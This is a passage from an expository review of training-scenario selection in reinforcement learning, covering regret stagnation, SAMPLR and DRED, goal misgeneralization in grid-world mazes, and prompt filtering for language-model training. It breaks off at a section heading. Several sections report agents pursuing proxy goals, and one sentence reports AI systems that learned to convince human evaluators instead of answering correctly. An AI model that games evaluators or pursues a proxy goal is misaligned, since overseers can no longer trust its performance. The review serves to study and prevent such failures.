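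*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) computes irreducible regret for a simulated physical system with a hidden orientation. It compares the best result achievable from the observations with the best achievable when the full state is known. The dynamics are known and the optimization is exact, so poor learning can't explain the difference. Ambiguity alone didn't necessarily cause regret, but regret remained when states that looked alike had conflicting best actions. In most simulators, a designer would have to estimate both results by training policies, and would overestimate irreducible regret if the policy without access to the hidden state were undertrained.

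### Why ordinary mazes drop out of training

Suppose the scenario space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for a policy that never finds the goal. An adversary that chooses only T-mazes gets a regret of 1 against a policy that guesses in them. If it gives ordinary mazes a share w of training, it gets at most 1 − 0.1w. An adversary with exact regret therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes. It must also place the goal on each side equally often, since otherwise the agent could lower its average regret by always turning towards the more likely side.

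At this equilibrium, a policy that guesses in T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it walks into walls in all other mazes or takes the shortest route through them. Both policies satisfy minimax regret, and training gives the agent no reason to move from one to the other. Dennis and colleagues' theorem about solving every solvable scenario doesn't apply, because it assumes that some policy can solve them all.

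Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. Its severity depends on the rewards. If a wrong turn in a T-maze earned 0 instead of −1, guessing would leave a regret of 0.5. The adversary would then keep choosing ordinary mazes until regret on them had fallen to 0.5, and improvement could stop there.

The entropy term that Monette and colleagues add to the adversary's objective slows the process but doesn't remove the cause. If half of the scenarios on the adversary's list are T-mazes and α is 0.05, ordinary mazes make up 12% of training when their regret is 0.9, but only about 1 scenario in 22,000 when it has fallen to 0.5.

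### Refining the minimax regret policy

Since many policies can have the same largest regret, Beukman and colleagues look for one that also does well elsewhere. They call their criterion Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It uses the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in a run, and works as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary regret game. This gives a minimax regret policy and the set of scenarios that the adversary samples, in this case the T-mazes.
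2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history that it can encounter in those scenarios.
3. Solve a new regret game. The adversary can choose only scenarios it hasn't sampled before, and the policy can change its behaviour only for histories that step 2 left free.
4. Add the newly sampled scenarios to the set and return to step 2, until the set covers the whole scenario space.

In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes. The adversary must now choose ordinary mazes, where all the regret is reducible, so the agent learns to solve them.

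Let π_i be the policy after round i. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every round reaches equilibrium,

- every π_i is a minimax regret policy for the whole scenario space;
- among scenarios that the adversary hadn't sampled before round i, the largest regret of π_i is no higher than that of π_{i−1}; and
- the regret of π_i in scenarios sampled in earlier rounds is the same as it was after those rounds.

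The theorem holds because the agent could keep its previous policy in each new game, so the largest regret on the remaining scenarios can't rise. Regret on the earlier scenarios can't change either, because the agent's behaviour there is fixed. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the remaining scenarios. For example, if an ordinary maze began with the same view as a T-maze, the agent would have to start it with the same guess.

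A small experiment by Beukman and colleagues shows that a policy can satisfy minimax regret and still have avoidable regret in some scenarios. The experiment has six one-step scenarios in three pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair look identical but reward opposite actions. In the pair with the largest rewards, ±1, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 1. In another pair, action A earns −0.1 in one scenario and 0.7 in the other, while action B earns 0.1 and −0.7. Choosing A with probability 7/8 gives a regret of 0.175 in both scenarios. But a policy that chooses A 30% of the time has a maximum regret of 0.98 in this pair, which is still below 1, so it can also satisfy minimax regret. Over 50 runs, ordinary regret-based training reached the optimum only for the pair with the largest rewards, while the refined method reached it for all three.

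Applying minimax regret afresh after every observation, using only the scenarios that are still possible, can make an agent ignore evidence. Beukman and colleagues show this with a bet on which of two scenarios the agent is in. The agent first sees a signal that matches the true scenario 99% of the time, then wins $100 if it bets correctly and loses $100 otherwise. Following the signal has an expected return of $98 in either scenario, so its regret is $2. But both scenarios are still possible after the signal, so minimax regret applied at that point makes the agent bet at random, which has a regret of $100 in the original game. Fixing behaviour for histories that earlier rounds covered avoids this inconsistency.

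### Experiments with levers, mazes and robots

The training algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these steps with robust replay. It fills one buffer with high-regret scenarios, then starts another after a fixed number of training rounds. Before storing a new scenario, it repeats the agent's actions in the scenarios from earlier buffers. If the agent would have made the same observations throughout one of them, ReMiDi rejects the new scenario. If only part of the run matches, it updates the policy on the rest. All buffers train a single network, so learning from later buffers can still change behaviour that the theory treats as fixed.

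In one experiment, the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the observation shows which lever is correct, pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1, so regret is at most 2. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess then averages about −9.7, for a regret of about 19.7, and no policy can do better across all the possible answers. Robust replay trained almost entirely on scenarios where the answer was hidden. In those scenarios, robust replay and ReMiDi both succeeded about 1 time in 64, as expected from guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever, while the policy trained by robust replay still chose roughly at random.

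In the maze experiment, half of the randomly generated scenarios were T-mazes. Robust replay with exact regret soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi did much better. A second maze experiment let the adversary blindfold the agent by replacing its observations with zeros. Robust replay chose blindfolded scenarios almost every time, but its policy still solved many ordinary mazes. Training on scenarios with high irreducible regret can therefore be useful when they require some of the same skills as other scenarios.

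The robot experiments used four simulated bodies. In one type of scenario, the robot had to walk forward while the simulator distorted its movements. In the other, it had to guess the correct sign of one action, receiving 10,000 if it was right and −10,000 if it was wrong. The table gives the average return over ten runs for walking without distortion.

| Robot | Robust replay | Worst-case adversary | ReMiDi |
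|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. But Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi only with robust replay and a worst-case adversary, not with domain randomization. In the maze and lever experiments, domain randomization would have spent half of training on the ordinary scenarios that robust replay neglected, so it might have avoided much of the problem.

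### How often the problem arises

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, and that such regret has seldom caused stagnation in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every scenario. For example, in the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to study goal misgeneralization, the agent sees the whole grid, including the cheese, so it has the information it needs to find the best route.

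Another reason, according to Beukman and colleagues, is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to keep selecting such scenarios, so the problem may grow as estimates improve. The improved estimate of Mead and colleagues would still favour T-mazes. If the critic correctly predicts a return of 0 at the junction, a wrong turn falls 1 below that prediction and counts the same as a mistake that practice could correct. Monette and colleagues give regret stagnation as a reason to consider other scores, such as learnability, but learnability also favours T-mazes. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which maximises learnability even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

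ReMiDi's main practical limitation is that it requires a way to determine which histories are possible in which scenarios. In a deterministic simulator, this can be checked by repeating the agent's actions. If the simulator includes chance events, or if camera noise makes every observation unique, comparing histories exactly no longer works. Beukman and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate how likely a history is in the earlier scenarios. In theory, ReMiDi may also require as many rounds as there are scenarios, so in practice they stopped after two to four buffers.

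When scenarios include teammates, high regret can reflect sabotage. Maximizing regret alone can produce incompetent teammates who work against the agent. *ROTATE* (2025), a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, therefore requires teammates to be competent from every state visited in training. If they only had to be competent from the start of the game, a teammate could still steer the agent into a situation and then play badly there.

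### Wrong inferences from a changed mix

Beukman and colleagues also prove that, at every history it can encounter, their refined policy acts as if it had assigned probabilities to the scenarios and updated them by Bayes' rule. These probabilities come from the adversary's choices rather than from deployment. In a T-maze, the policy treats the goal as equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the goal is on the left in 95% of T-mazes in deployment, always turning left would earn an average reward of 0.9, while guessing would earn 0.

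This difficulty affects any method that changes how often scenarios occur. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and ice that is hard to see. If an adversary selects icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn that ice is common and drive slowly even in fair weather.

Suppose 1% of roads are icy in deployment and 50% in training, and the car ahead brakes early on every icy road and on 10% of dry ones. After seeing it brake early, the probability of ice is

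0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 9%

in deployment, but 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91% in training. A policy that is optimal for the training mix may therefore react wrongly to the same observation in deployment. Jiang and colleagues show that changing the mix does no such harm when the history reveals the scenario completely, as long as training includes every scenario that can occur in deployment.

One correction is to draw the hidden facts at their deployment frequencies and let the adversary choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which one is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 when it is. The banana is correct the other 30% of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the banana is better because it earns 3 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust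 replay did worst because its adversary kept changing which fruit was correct. Domain randomization used the true odds but struggled to learn the longer routes. Keeping the true odds for the fruit and letting the adversary choose the rooms gave the best results.

With icy roads, this correction means that the agent rarely practises on ice. The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the adversary select icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them:

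1. The adversary selects a high-regret scenario, and the agent chooses an action from what it has observed.
2. A second simulator copies the current physical state and redraws the hidden facts, such as the location of the ice, from their deployment probabilities given the agent's history.
3. The program applies the agent's action in the second simulator and updates the policy on the resulting reward and next state.

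The agent therefore practises in situations that icy roads lead to, but learns which actions are best given the true odds of ice. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is within ε of optimal on the highest-regret scenarios, it is within ε of optimal on histories from every scenario in the space, including rare ones. "Optimal" means best under the deployment probabilities, given what the agent can observe.

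SAMPLR was tested in a car-racing simulator with invisible ice. The share of track covered by ice varied between training tracks, averaging about 6%. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten runs. In "true odds", the program sampled the ice at its deployment frequency and the adversary chose only the track.

| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust replay | True odds | SAMPLR |
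|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did significantly better than the other methods at 40% ice and above, and this greater robustness came with almost no loss of performance on the deployment mix. Robust replay selected too little ice, the opposite of the failure in the introductory example. This was probably because higher returns were possible on dry tracks, which left more room for regret.

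SAMPLR requires the deployment probabilities of the hidden facts and a simulator that can be set to any state. It also assumes that the adversary keeps sampling every scenario that occurs in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation breaks this assumption. SAMPLR could teach the agent the better guess in a T-maze, but it can't help with ordinary mazes that never appear in training.

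*Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies a related problem, in which hidden factors make the best decisions in a training task differ from those in the target task. The paper derives a condition for choosing training tasks whose best decisions carry over. The method requires only qualitative knowledge of which factors influence which in the target task.

### The cost in ordinary scenarios

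Training for scenarios that never occur in deployment can make a policy worse in the ones that do. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) tests for this effect using mazes. In the target mazes, moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it should explore mossy areas first. But the simulator can also produce mazes where moss is unrelated to the goal or grows far from it, and a policy that has to do well in every maze can't rely on moss.

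Garcin and colleagues had 512 example mazes from the target distribution, but domain randomization, robust replay and ACCEL generated their training mazes from the wider space. All three methods did poorly on both the 512 examples and 2,048 new target mazes, so they failed because their training mazes differed from the target mazes rather than because they had memorized particular mazes.

DRED trains a generator on the examples, so that new mazes are likely to have the same relation between moss, lava and goal. It then uses prioritized replay on the examples and the generated mazes. Over five runs, its average return on the new target mazes was about 1.2 times that of the next best method. It also solved about twice as many unusual target mazes as the next best method, and three times as many mazes with nine times the area. Staying close to the target distribution therefore improved both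 ordinary performance and robustness to rare scenarios within that distribution. These results do not cover mazes outside the target, where following the moss could lead the agent away from the goal.

Garcin and colleagues started ACCEL from the same 512 example mazes, but its edits soon moved training away from the target. In another version, they trained mainly on the examples at first and gradually increased the share of edited mazes. This version outperformed every other method except DRED with its learned generator. A designer with even a few hundred realistic scenarios can therefore limit the drift by continuing to train on them while the adversary adds new ones.

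## Regret and the learning of a wrong goal

In Garcin and colleagues' mazes, moss was a useful clue to the goal's location. But when a clue is almost always right, an agent can learn to pursue the clue instead of the goal. In the experiment with a simulated mouse, the mouse kept heading for the top left corner because the cheese had nearly always been there in training. A cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking policy behave alike in almost all of those training mazes, so nobody notices the difference until the cheese is somewhere else.

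*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this kind of error, goal misgeneralization, with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible, like a mouse that keeps bumping into walls. A researcher can tell the two apart by scoring the same runs separately for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. An incompetent mouse scores badly on both, while a corner-seeking mouse scores well on the corner but badly on the cheese.

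The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must pass obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In another of the 2022 experiments, agents needed keys to open chests. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents that trained with twice as many chests as keys. Given twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although they could use only half of them.

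In these experiments, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A competent agent with the wrong goal may do more damage than an incompetent one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that training methods could make outcomes worse if they make an agent's abilities more robust but not its goals.

### Distinguishing scenarios

Training can correct a corner-seeking mouse only in mazes where going to the corner costs it reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define these mazes by comparing a true goal (the cheese) with a proxy goal (the corner):

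- A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A scenario is distinguishing with margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best achievable.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner. A maze with unreachable cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets a true return of 0. Most mazes with reachable cheese outside the corner are distinguishing.

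The word "some" in the definition matters when walls cut off the corner. Every policy, including one that avoids the cheese, is then equally good at reaching the corner, so the maze counts as distinguishing. But a particular corner-seeking mouse might still happen to reach the cheese, and training would then not correct it. If C is above zero, a scenario can fall into neither class when every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal comes within C of the best true return but at least one falls short of it.

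Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a deployment shift in which the share of distinguishing scenarios rises from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is most dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1, because training then gives almost no reason to prefer the true goal, and deployment almost always requires it.

### Two theorems about approximate training

Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so both theorems allow a tolerance ε. Both theorems also assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy can observe which scenario it is in.

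The theorem about average return covers domain randomization. If α is at most ε, there is a policy whose average return in training is within ε of the best. In deployment, that policy is optimal for the proxy goal, but its true return is more than βC below the best.

The proof constructs this policy from rules that are optimal for the proxy goal. In each distinguishing scenario, the policy follows such a rule that loses more than C of true return. At least one exists by the definition of a distinguishing scenario. In every other scenario, the policy follows any rule that is optimal for the proxy goal, since by definition that rule is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the policy therefore loses return only in the distinguishing scenarios, which make up a share α of the total. It loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, distinguishing scenarios make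 up a share β, and the policy loses more than C in each of them.

According to the theorem about regret, if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best achievable under any deployment distribution over the scenario space.

Besides the earlier guarantee about averages, the proof uses the fact that the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero, because the policy observes its scenario and so a single policy can act optimally in all of them. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every scenario, and therefore on average under any mixture of scenarios. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't need to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn.

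Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02 and deployment contains only distinguishing mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner is optimal in 99% of training mazes. Even if it gets 0 in the rest, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it can get 0 every time. With a discount factor of 0.999, cheese 20 steps away is worth 0.98, and a policy within 0.02 of minimax regret would get at least 0.96 in that maze.

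Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse: a policy within ε of the best return under every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. This follows from considering distributions that always produce the same scenario. A designer who wants protection against every shift within the scenario space therefore can't use a weaker condition, though one concerned only with a particular shift can.

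The regret theorem assumes an adversary that always finds the worst scenario. In an approximate equilibrium, the policy could lower its regret by at most ε and the adversary could raise it by at most δ, and the bound becomes ε + δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the policy falls short by at most 0.07. But if the adversary never finds a maze with moved cheese, δ can be close to 1, and the bound gives no protection.

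### Whether the same tolerance is a fair comparison

The theorems give both objectives the same tolerance, but 0.02 doesn't mean the same thing for each. Let G be a policy's average regret in the distinguishing training scenarios. Its average regret over all of training is at least αG, so a policy within ε of the best training average has

G ≤ ε/α.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, this gives G ≤ 2, which doesn't restrict G. With ε = 0.0002, it gives G ≤ 0.02. Domain randomization would therefore also rule out the corner-seeking mouse if training came 100 times closer to the optimum, at least when the distinguishing mazes are mixed in the same proportions as in training.

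Any policy within 0.02 of minimax regret is also within 0.02 of the best training average, but the reverse is false. A smaller set of policies therefore meets the regret condition, and reaching it could take far more training. A mouse that solves every maze except one has a nearly perfect average return, but its regret in that maze is close to 1, so it falls far short of the regret condition. A tolerance of 0.02 on the largest regret may well be harder to reach than a tolerance of 0.0002 on the average.

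The theorems compare what each objective permits, but don't establish what a given amount of computation achieves under each. The practical argument for regret is that it can strengthen the training signal. An adversary that fills training with distinguishing mazes raises the corner-seeking mouse's average loss from 0.01 to almost 1, which is much easier to learn from. The adversary then has the difficult task of finding those mazes.

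The average-return theorem also proves only that a bad policy exists within the tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they describe the possibility of goal misgeneralization and don't model which policy a network tends to learn.

### The premises

A mouse that sees the whole maze meets the condition that the policy knows its scenario, but many robots have too limited a view to meet it. For such agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound of ε + g, where g is the lowest maximum regret that a single policy can achieve, minus the lowest average regret that a single policy can achieve in deployment.

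This bound can be very weak. If the scenario space contains the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues but deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, g is 1, and the bound allows the agent to fail in every deployment maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues propose would restore the guarantee.

The designer must also be able to train in distinguishing scenarios. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is often realistic, because simulators and learned models of the world can produce a very wide range of situations. It is less realistic when the distinguishing scenario depends on something no simulator includes, such as a change in how people respond to the agent.

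The reward must be right in those scenarios too, and they are the ones where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. A designer who has only pictured cheese in the corner may write a reward that checks the mouse's position instead of the cheese's. A corner-seeking mouse then has zero measured regret in every maze. This is goal misspecification, in which the designer supplies an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. Selecting scenarios by regret would not fix such a reward, because regret is calculated from the reward as written.

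### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze, all based on the environments of Langosco di Langosco and colleagues. Each maze was a 13-by-13 grid with a limit of 128 steps, and each square was blocked with probability 1/4.

| World | Usual training scenario | Distinguishing scenario | Training steps | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 200 million | 8 |
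| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 200 million | 3 |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million | 5 |

In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach the dish, and reaching the cheese or the dish ends the run. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The proxy goal also rewards collecting keys. When keys are scarce, collecting all of them makes sense, but when there are only three chests, going after ten keys wastes time.

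The researchers set the share of distinguishing scenarios in the training generator to 0%, 100% or one of five values from 0.001% to 10%. They compared domain randomization with robust replay, which stores and repeats high-regret scenarios, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but could not turn an ordinary scenario into a distinguishing one.

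Both regret-based methods used two measures of regret. The estimated version took the highest return the agent had achieved in a scenario and subtracted its current average. The exact version computed the best possible return instead. For the two cheese worlds, this required only the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze.

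Each trained policy then ran on 256 test scenarios from the distinguishing generator. A few of these had no solution, so even a perfect policy would score below the maximum. The best available reference was a policy trained only on distinguishing scenarios.

### What training at low shares produced

With domain randomization, distinguishing scenarios had to make up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, the thresholds given earlier. Keys and Chests also needed about 10%, while 2% had been enough in the earlier CoinRun experiments. At lower shares, the policies were competent but pursued the wrong goal. They still did well in ordinary scenarios, but in distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than there were chests to open.

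The regret-based methods still learned the right goal at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and regret measure did so at 1%, and some did at even lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. Robust replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based combinations.

A run of 200 million steps contains about 6,100 training rounds with 256 simulated mazes each, so domain randomization draws roughly 1.6 million mazes. If 1% of them are distinguishing, it draws about 16,000 distinguishing mazes, which was too few to change the mouse's goal in Cheese in the Corner. At 0.001%, it draws about 16. Robust replay scores two batches of new mazes for every batch it trains on, so it would find about 31. ACCEL would find about 16, but it can make many edited copies of each.

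In most cases, distinguishing scenarios made up a larger share of the adversary's selections than of the generator's output. This supports the theory's explanation for the improvement. The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this failure to the regret estimate. When a maze has few chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best return so far is a poor guide to the best possible return. Suppose the agent averages 1 in a distinguishing maze where 2.9 is possible, and its best run there earned 1.2. The estimated regret is 0.2, although the true regret is 1.9. In an ordinary maze where it averages 2.2 and once earned 2.8, the estimate is 0.6. The adversary therefore ranks the ordinary maze higher, and ACCEL fills its buffer with variations on it. Robust replay suffered less from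 the same error because it doesn't create variations of the mazes it wrongly selects.

This failure is serious in practice because a designer can seldom compute exact regret. Keys and Chests is also the most complicated of the three worlds, and computing exact regret there requires enumerating every sensible plan. Learnability, which these experiments didn't test, would not obviously help, because it is zero wherever a corner-seeking mouse always fails.

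None of the methods produced a policy that was robust everywhere. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one trained policy per setting and tested it in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Stronger adversaries and higher shares produced policies that succeeded for more cheese positions, but some policies had blind spots, cheese positions for which the mouse failed. A policy with a blind spot has a large maximum regret and doesn't meet the condition of the regret theorem, even if its average over 256 test mazes is high.

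When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected scenarios by the negative of the current return instead of by regret, the resulting policies failed even in ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, between about half and four-fifths of the scenarios in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with 18% of those from the ordinary generator. They also prove that the maximin rule can permit goal misgeneralization whenever some scenarios have a low best return, because a policy can then do equally badly in other scenarios without lowering its worst-case return.

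### Training longer and changing what the mouse sees

All methods got the same number of steps for updating the policy, but the regret-based ones needed extra runs to score scenarios. In the cheese worlds, the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization. A fair objection is that domain randomization could have used the extra time for more training.

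Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending domain randomization to 1.5 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the reported speeds. At a share of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits the theory, because longer training brings the policy closer to the best average and so reduces the tolerance. At lower shares, the extra training had diminishing returns, and domain randomization still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200 million steps. In this world at least, the regret-based methods reached the right goal with less computation, which partly answers the concern about equal tolerances. The long runs covered only this world, where domain randomization had been most robust, with three runs per setting.

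Results in the same world also depended on how the agent saw the scenario. The mouse received a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. One grid marked the cheese, but six identical grids marked the dish. The researchers added these copies to make the dish more prominent and the wrong goal more likely to be learned. When only one grid marked the dish, all methods were somewhat robust, even at small shares. Adding copies made domain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The gap between the methods in this world is therefore partly due to the added copies, although real proxies may be just as prominent.

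In another experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing training mazes appeared only within a small square region around the corner, while in the test mazes it could appear anywhere. Domain randomization did badly at every region size tested. The regret-based methods selected the distinguishing mazes more often and sometimes learned to find cheese across the whole maze. The theorem does not guarantee this success, since the test included positions that no training maze had contained.

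### When training contains no distinguishing scenarios

At a share of zero, the main versions of all the methods learned the wrong goal. The cause is the training data, not the algorithms. If the two goals have the same optimal policies in every training scenario, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret in any of them, and no reweighting of the scenarios can distinguish the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose training can return any capable agent that is optimal in the training scenarios, and a second goal is indistinguishable from the intended one in those scenarios but diverges sharply from it somewhere else. Then training may return an agent that competently pursues the second goal.

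Abdel Sadek and colleagues got round the problem by letting ACCEL make different edits. They compared four versions, each making 12 small changes to a scenario:

- The version from the main experiments could never change whether a scenario was distinguishing.
- In another version, the last change placed the cheese afresh, at random with probability α and otherwise back in the corner.
- A mixed version sometimes placed the cheese afresh in this way and sometimes left it alone.
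- In the unrestricted version, the last change always moved the cheese to a random square.

The unrestricted version learned the right goal with either measure of regret, even when the generator produced no distinguishing scenarios. The version that placed the cheese afresh with probability α did worse than the main version, because most edits of a distinguishing maze put the cheese back in the corner. The mixed version's results fell in between.

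The success of the unrestricted version is weak evidence for the value of regret in particular. Its edits produce mazes with the cheese in a random position, and a designer who can write such edits can also write a generator that places the cheese at random. An agent trained with domain randomization on that generator learns the right goal. The case shows that someone has to make the position of the cheese a free parameter. This requires less foresight than guessing the proxy, since the designer only needs to realize that the cheese could be elsewhere, not that the mouse might be heading for the corner. For scenarios that nobody can produce before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that asks an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

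### Which goal an agent learns

A designer who knew which wrong goals were likely could look for scenarios that expose them. But in Dorn et al., *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often hard to explain. A real mouse policy might go for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The regret theorem still covers this case, because it depends only on how much return the policy loses, not on which goal it pursues.

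Brown and Young (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents had a single target, such as a red cross, and others switched to a second target halfway through. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings, some of which included colours and shapes it had not seen in training.

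The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object from some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairings. Agents generally chose by shape more than by colour. They also kept some of their preference for the first target's features after training on the second. If both targets had the same colour, for example, the agents valued that colour more and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

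These experiments didn't involve an adversary, but if goals from early training persist, an adversary that finds its first distinguishing maze late in training may have to undo a preference for the corner that has already formed. A method that starts with varied scenarios would avoid this. Neither theorem accounts for the order of training. Brown and Young also propose a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A designer could use such predictions to decide which proxies to test for, though Brown and Young's mazes are as small and artificial as the mouse's.

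### Falling short and doing harm

A regret bound limits how far an agent falls short of optimal performance, which is different from limiting how much harm the agent does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this criticism of theoretical work that measures performance against the optimum in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it, which they call the baseline value. An agent is harmful if it does worse than this baseline.

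To measure the harm, they use another reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. It is typically far below the baseline. The closer an agent's performance is to it, the more of the existing benefits of human activity the agent has undone.

Suppose the best possible return is 1 and an agent gets 0.5, so its regret is 0.5. If the return without any agent would be 0.2, the agent is a clear improvement, but if it would be 0.8, people would be better off without the agent. Regret is the same in both cases, so an adversary that selects scenarios by regret gives them equal priority.

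The criticism has less force when regret is very small. A policy with a regret of at most 0.02 beats the baseline in every scenario where the best return is more than 0.02 above the baseline's. But return is an average over runs, so a regret of 0.02 can mean either that the mouse is always slightly slow or that it fails completely once in 50 runs. If a return of 0 means a wrecked warehouse rather than a mouse that doesn't reach the cheese, one run in 50 is far too many. If the designer scores a wreck as 0, a harmless failure as 0.99 and success as 1, a tolerance of 0.02 still allows a wreck in one run in 50. It also allows an agent that always fails harmlessly, since that agent's regret is only 0.01.

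## Choosing scenarios for language models and their agents

For a language model, the scenario space contains every prompt or task that someone could write. A short list of free parameters can't describe this space, and for most tasks nobody can compute the best achievable return. Developers therefore choose training tasks using substitutes for regret, such as how often the model solves a task or how much a hint improves its results.

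### Prompts that give no signal

After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each task, a program marks them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), attempt i gets the score

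A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the whole group of attempts at the same prompt.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the 16 attempts at that prompt don't change the model.

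If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. This is almost 1 for p = 0.5, 56% for p = 0.05 and 15% for p = 0.01. The average squared difference from the mean, before dividing by s, is p(1 − p), which is learnability. Dropping prompts that the model always or never solves is therefore a crude form of selection by learnability, and keeping only those with success rates from 20% to 80% means keeping those with learnability of at least 0.16.

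This kind of filter also removes many prompts with a wrong answer key, since the model rarely produces the wrong answer in the key. But like learnability, it drops solvable prompts that the model can't yet solve and keeps yes-or-no questions that nobody could answer from the prompt.

### Rewarding a model for tasks of the right difficulty

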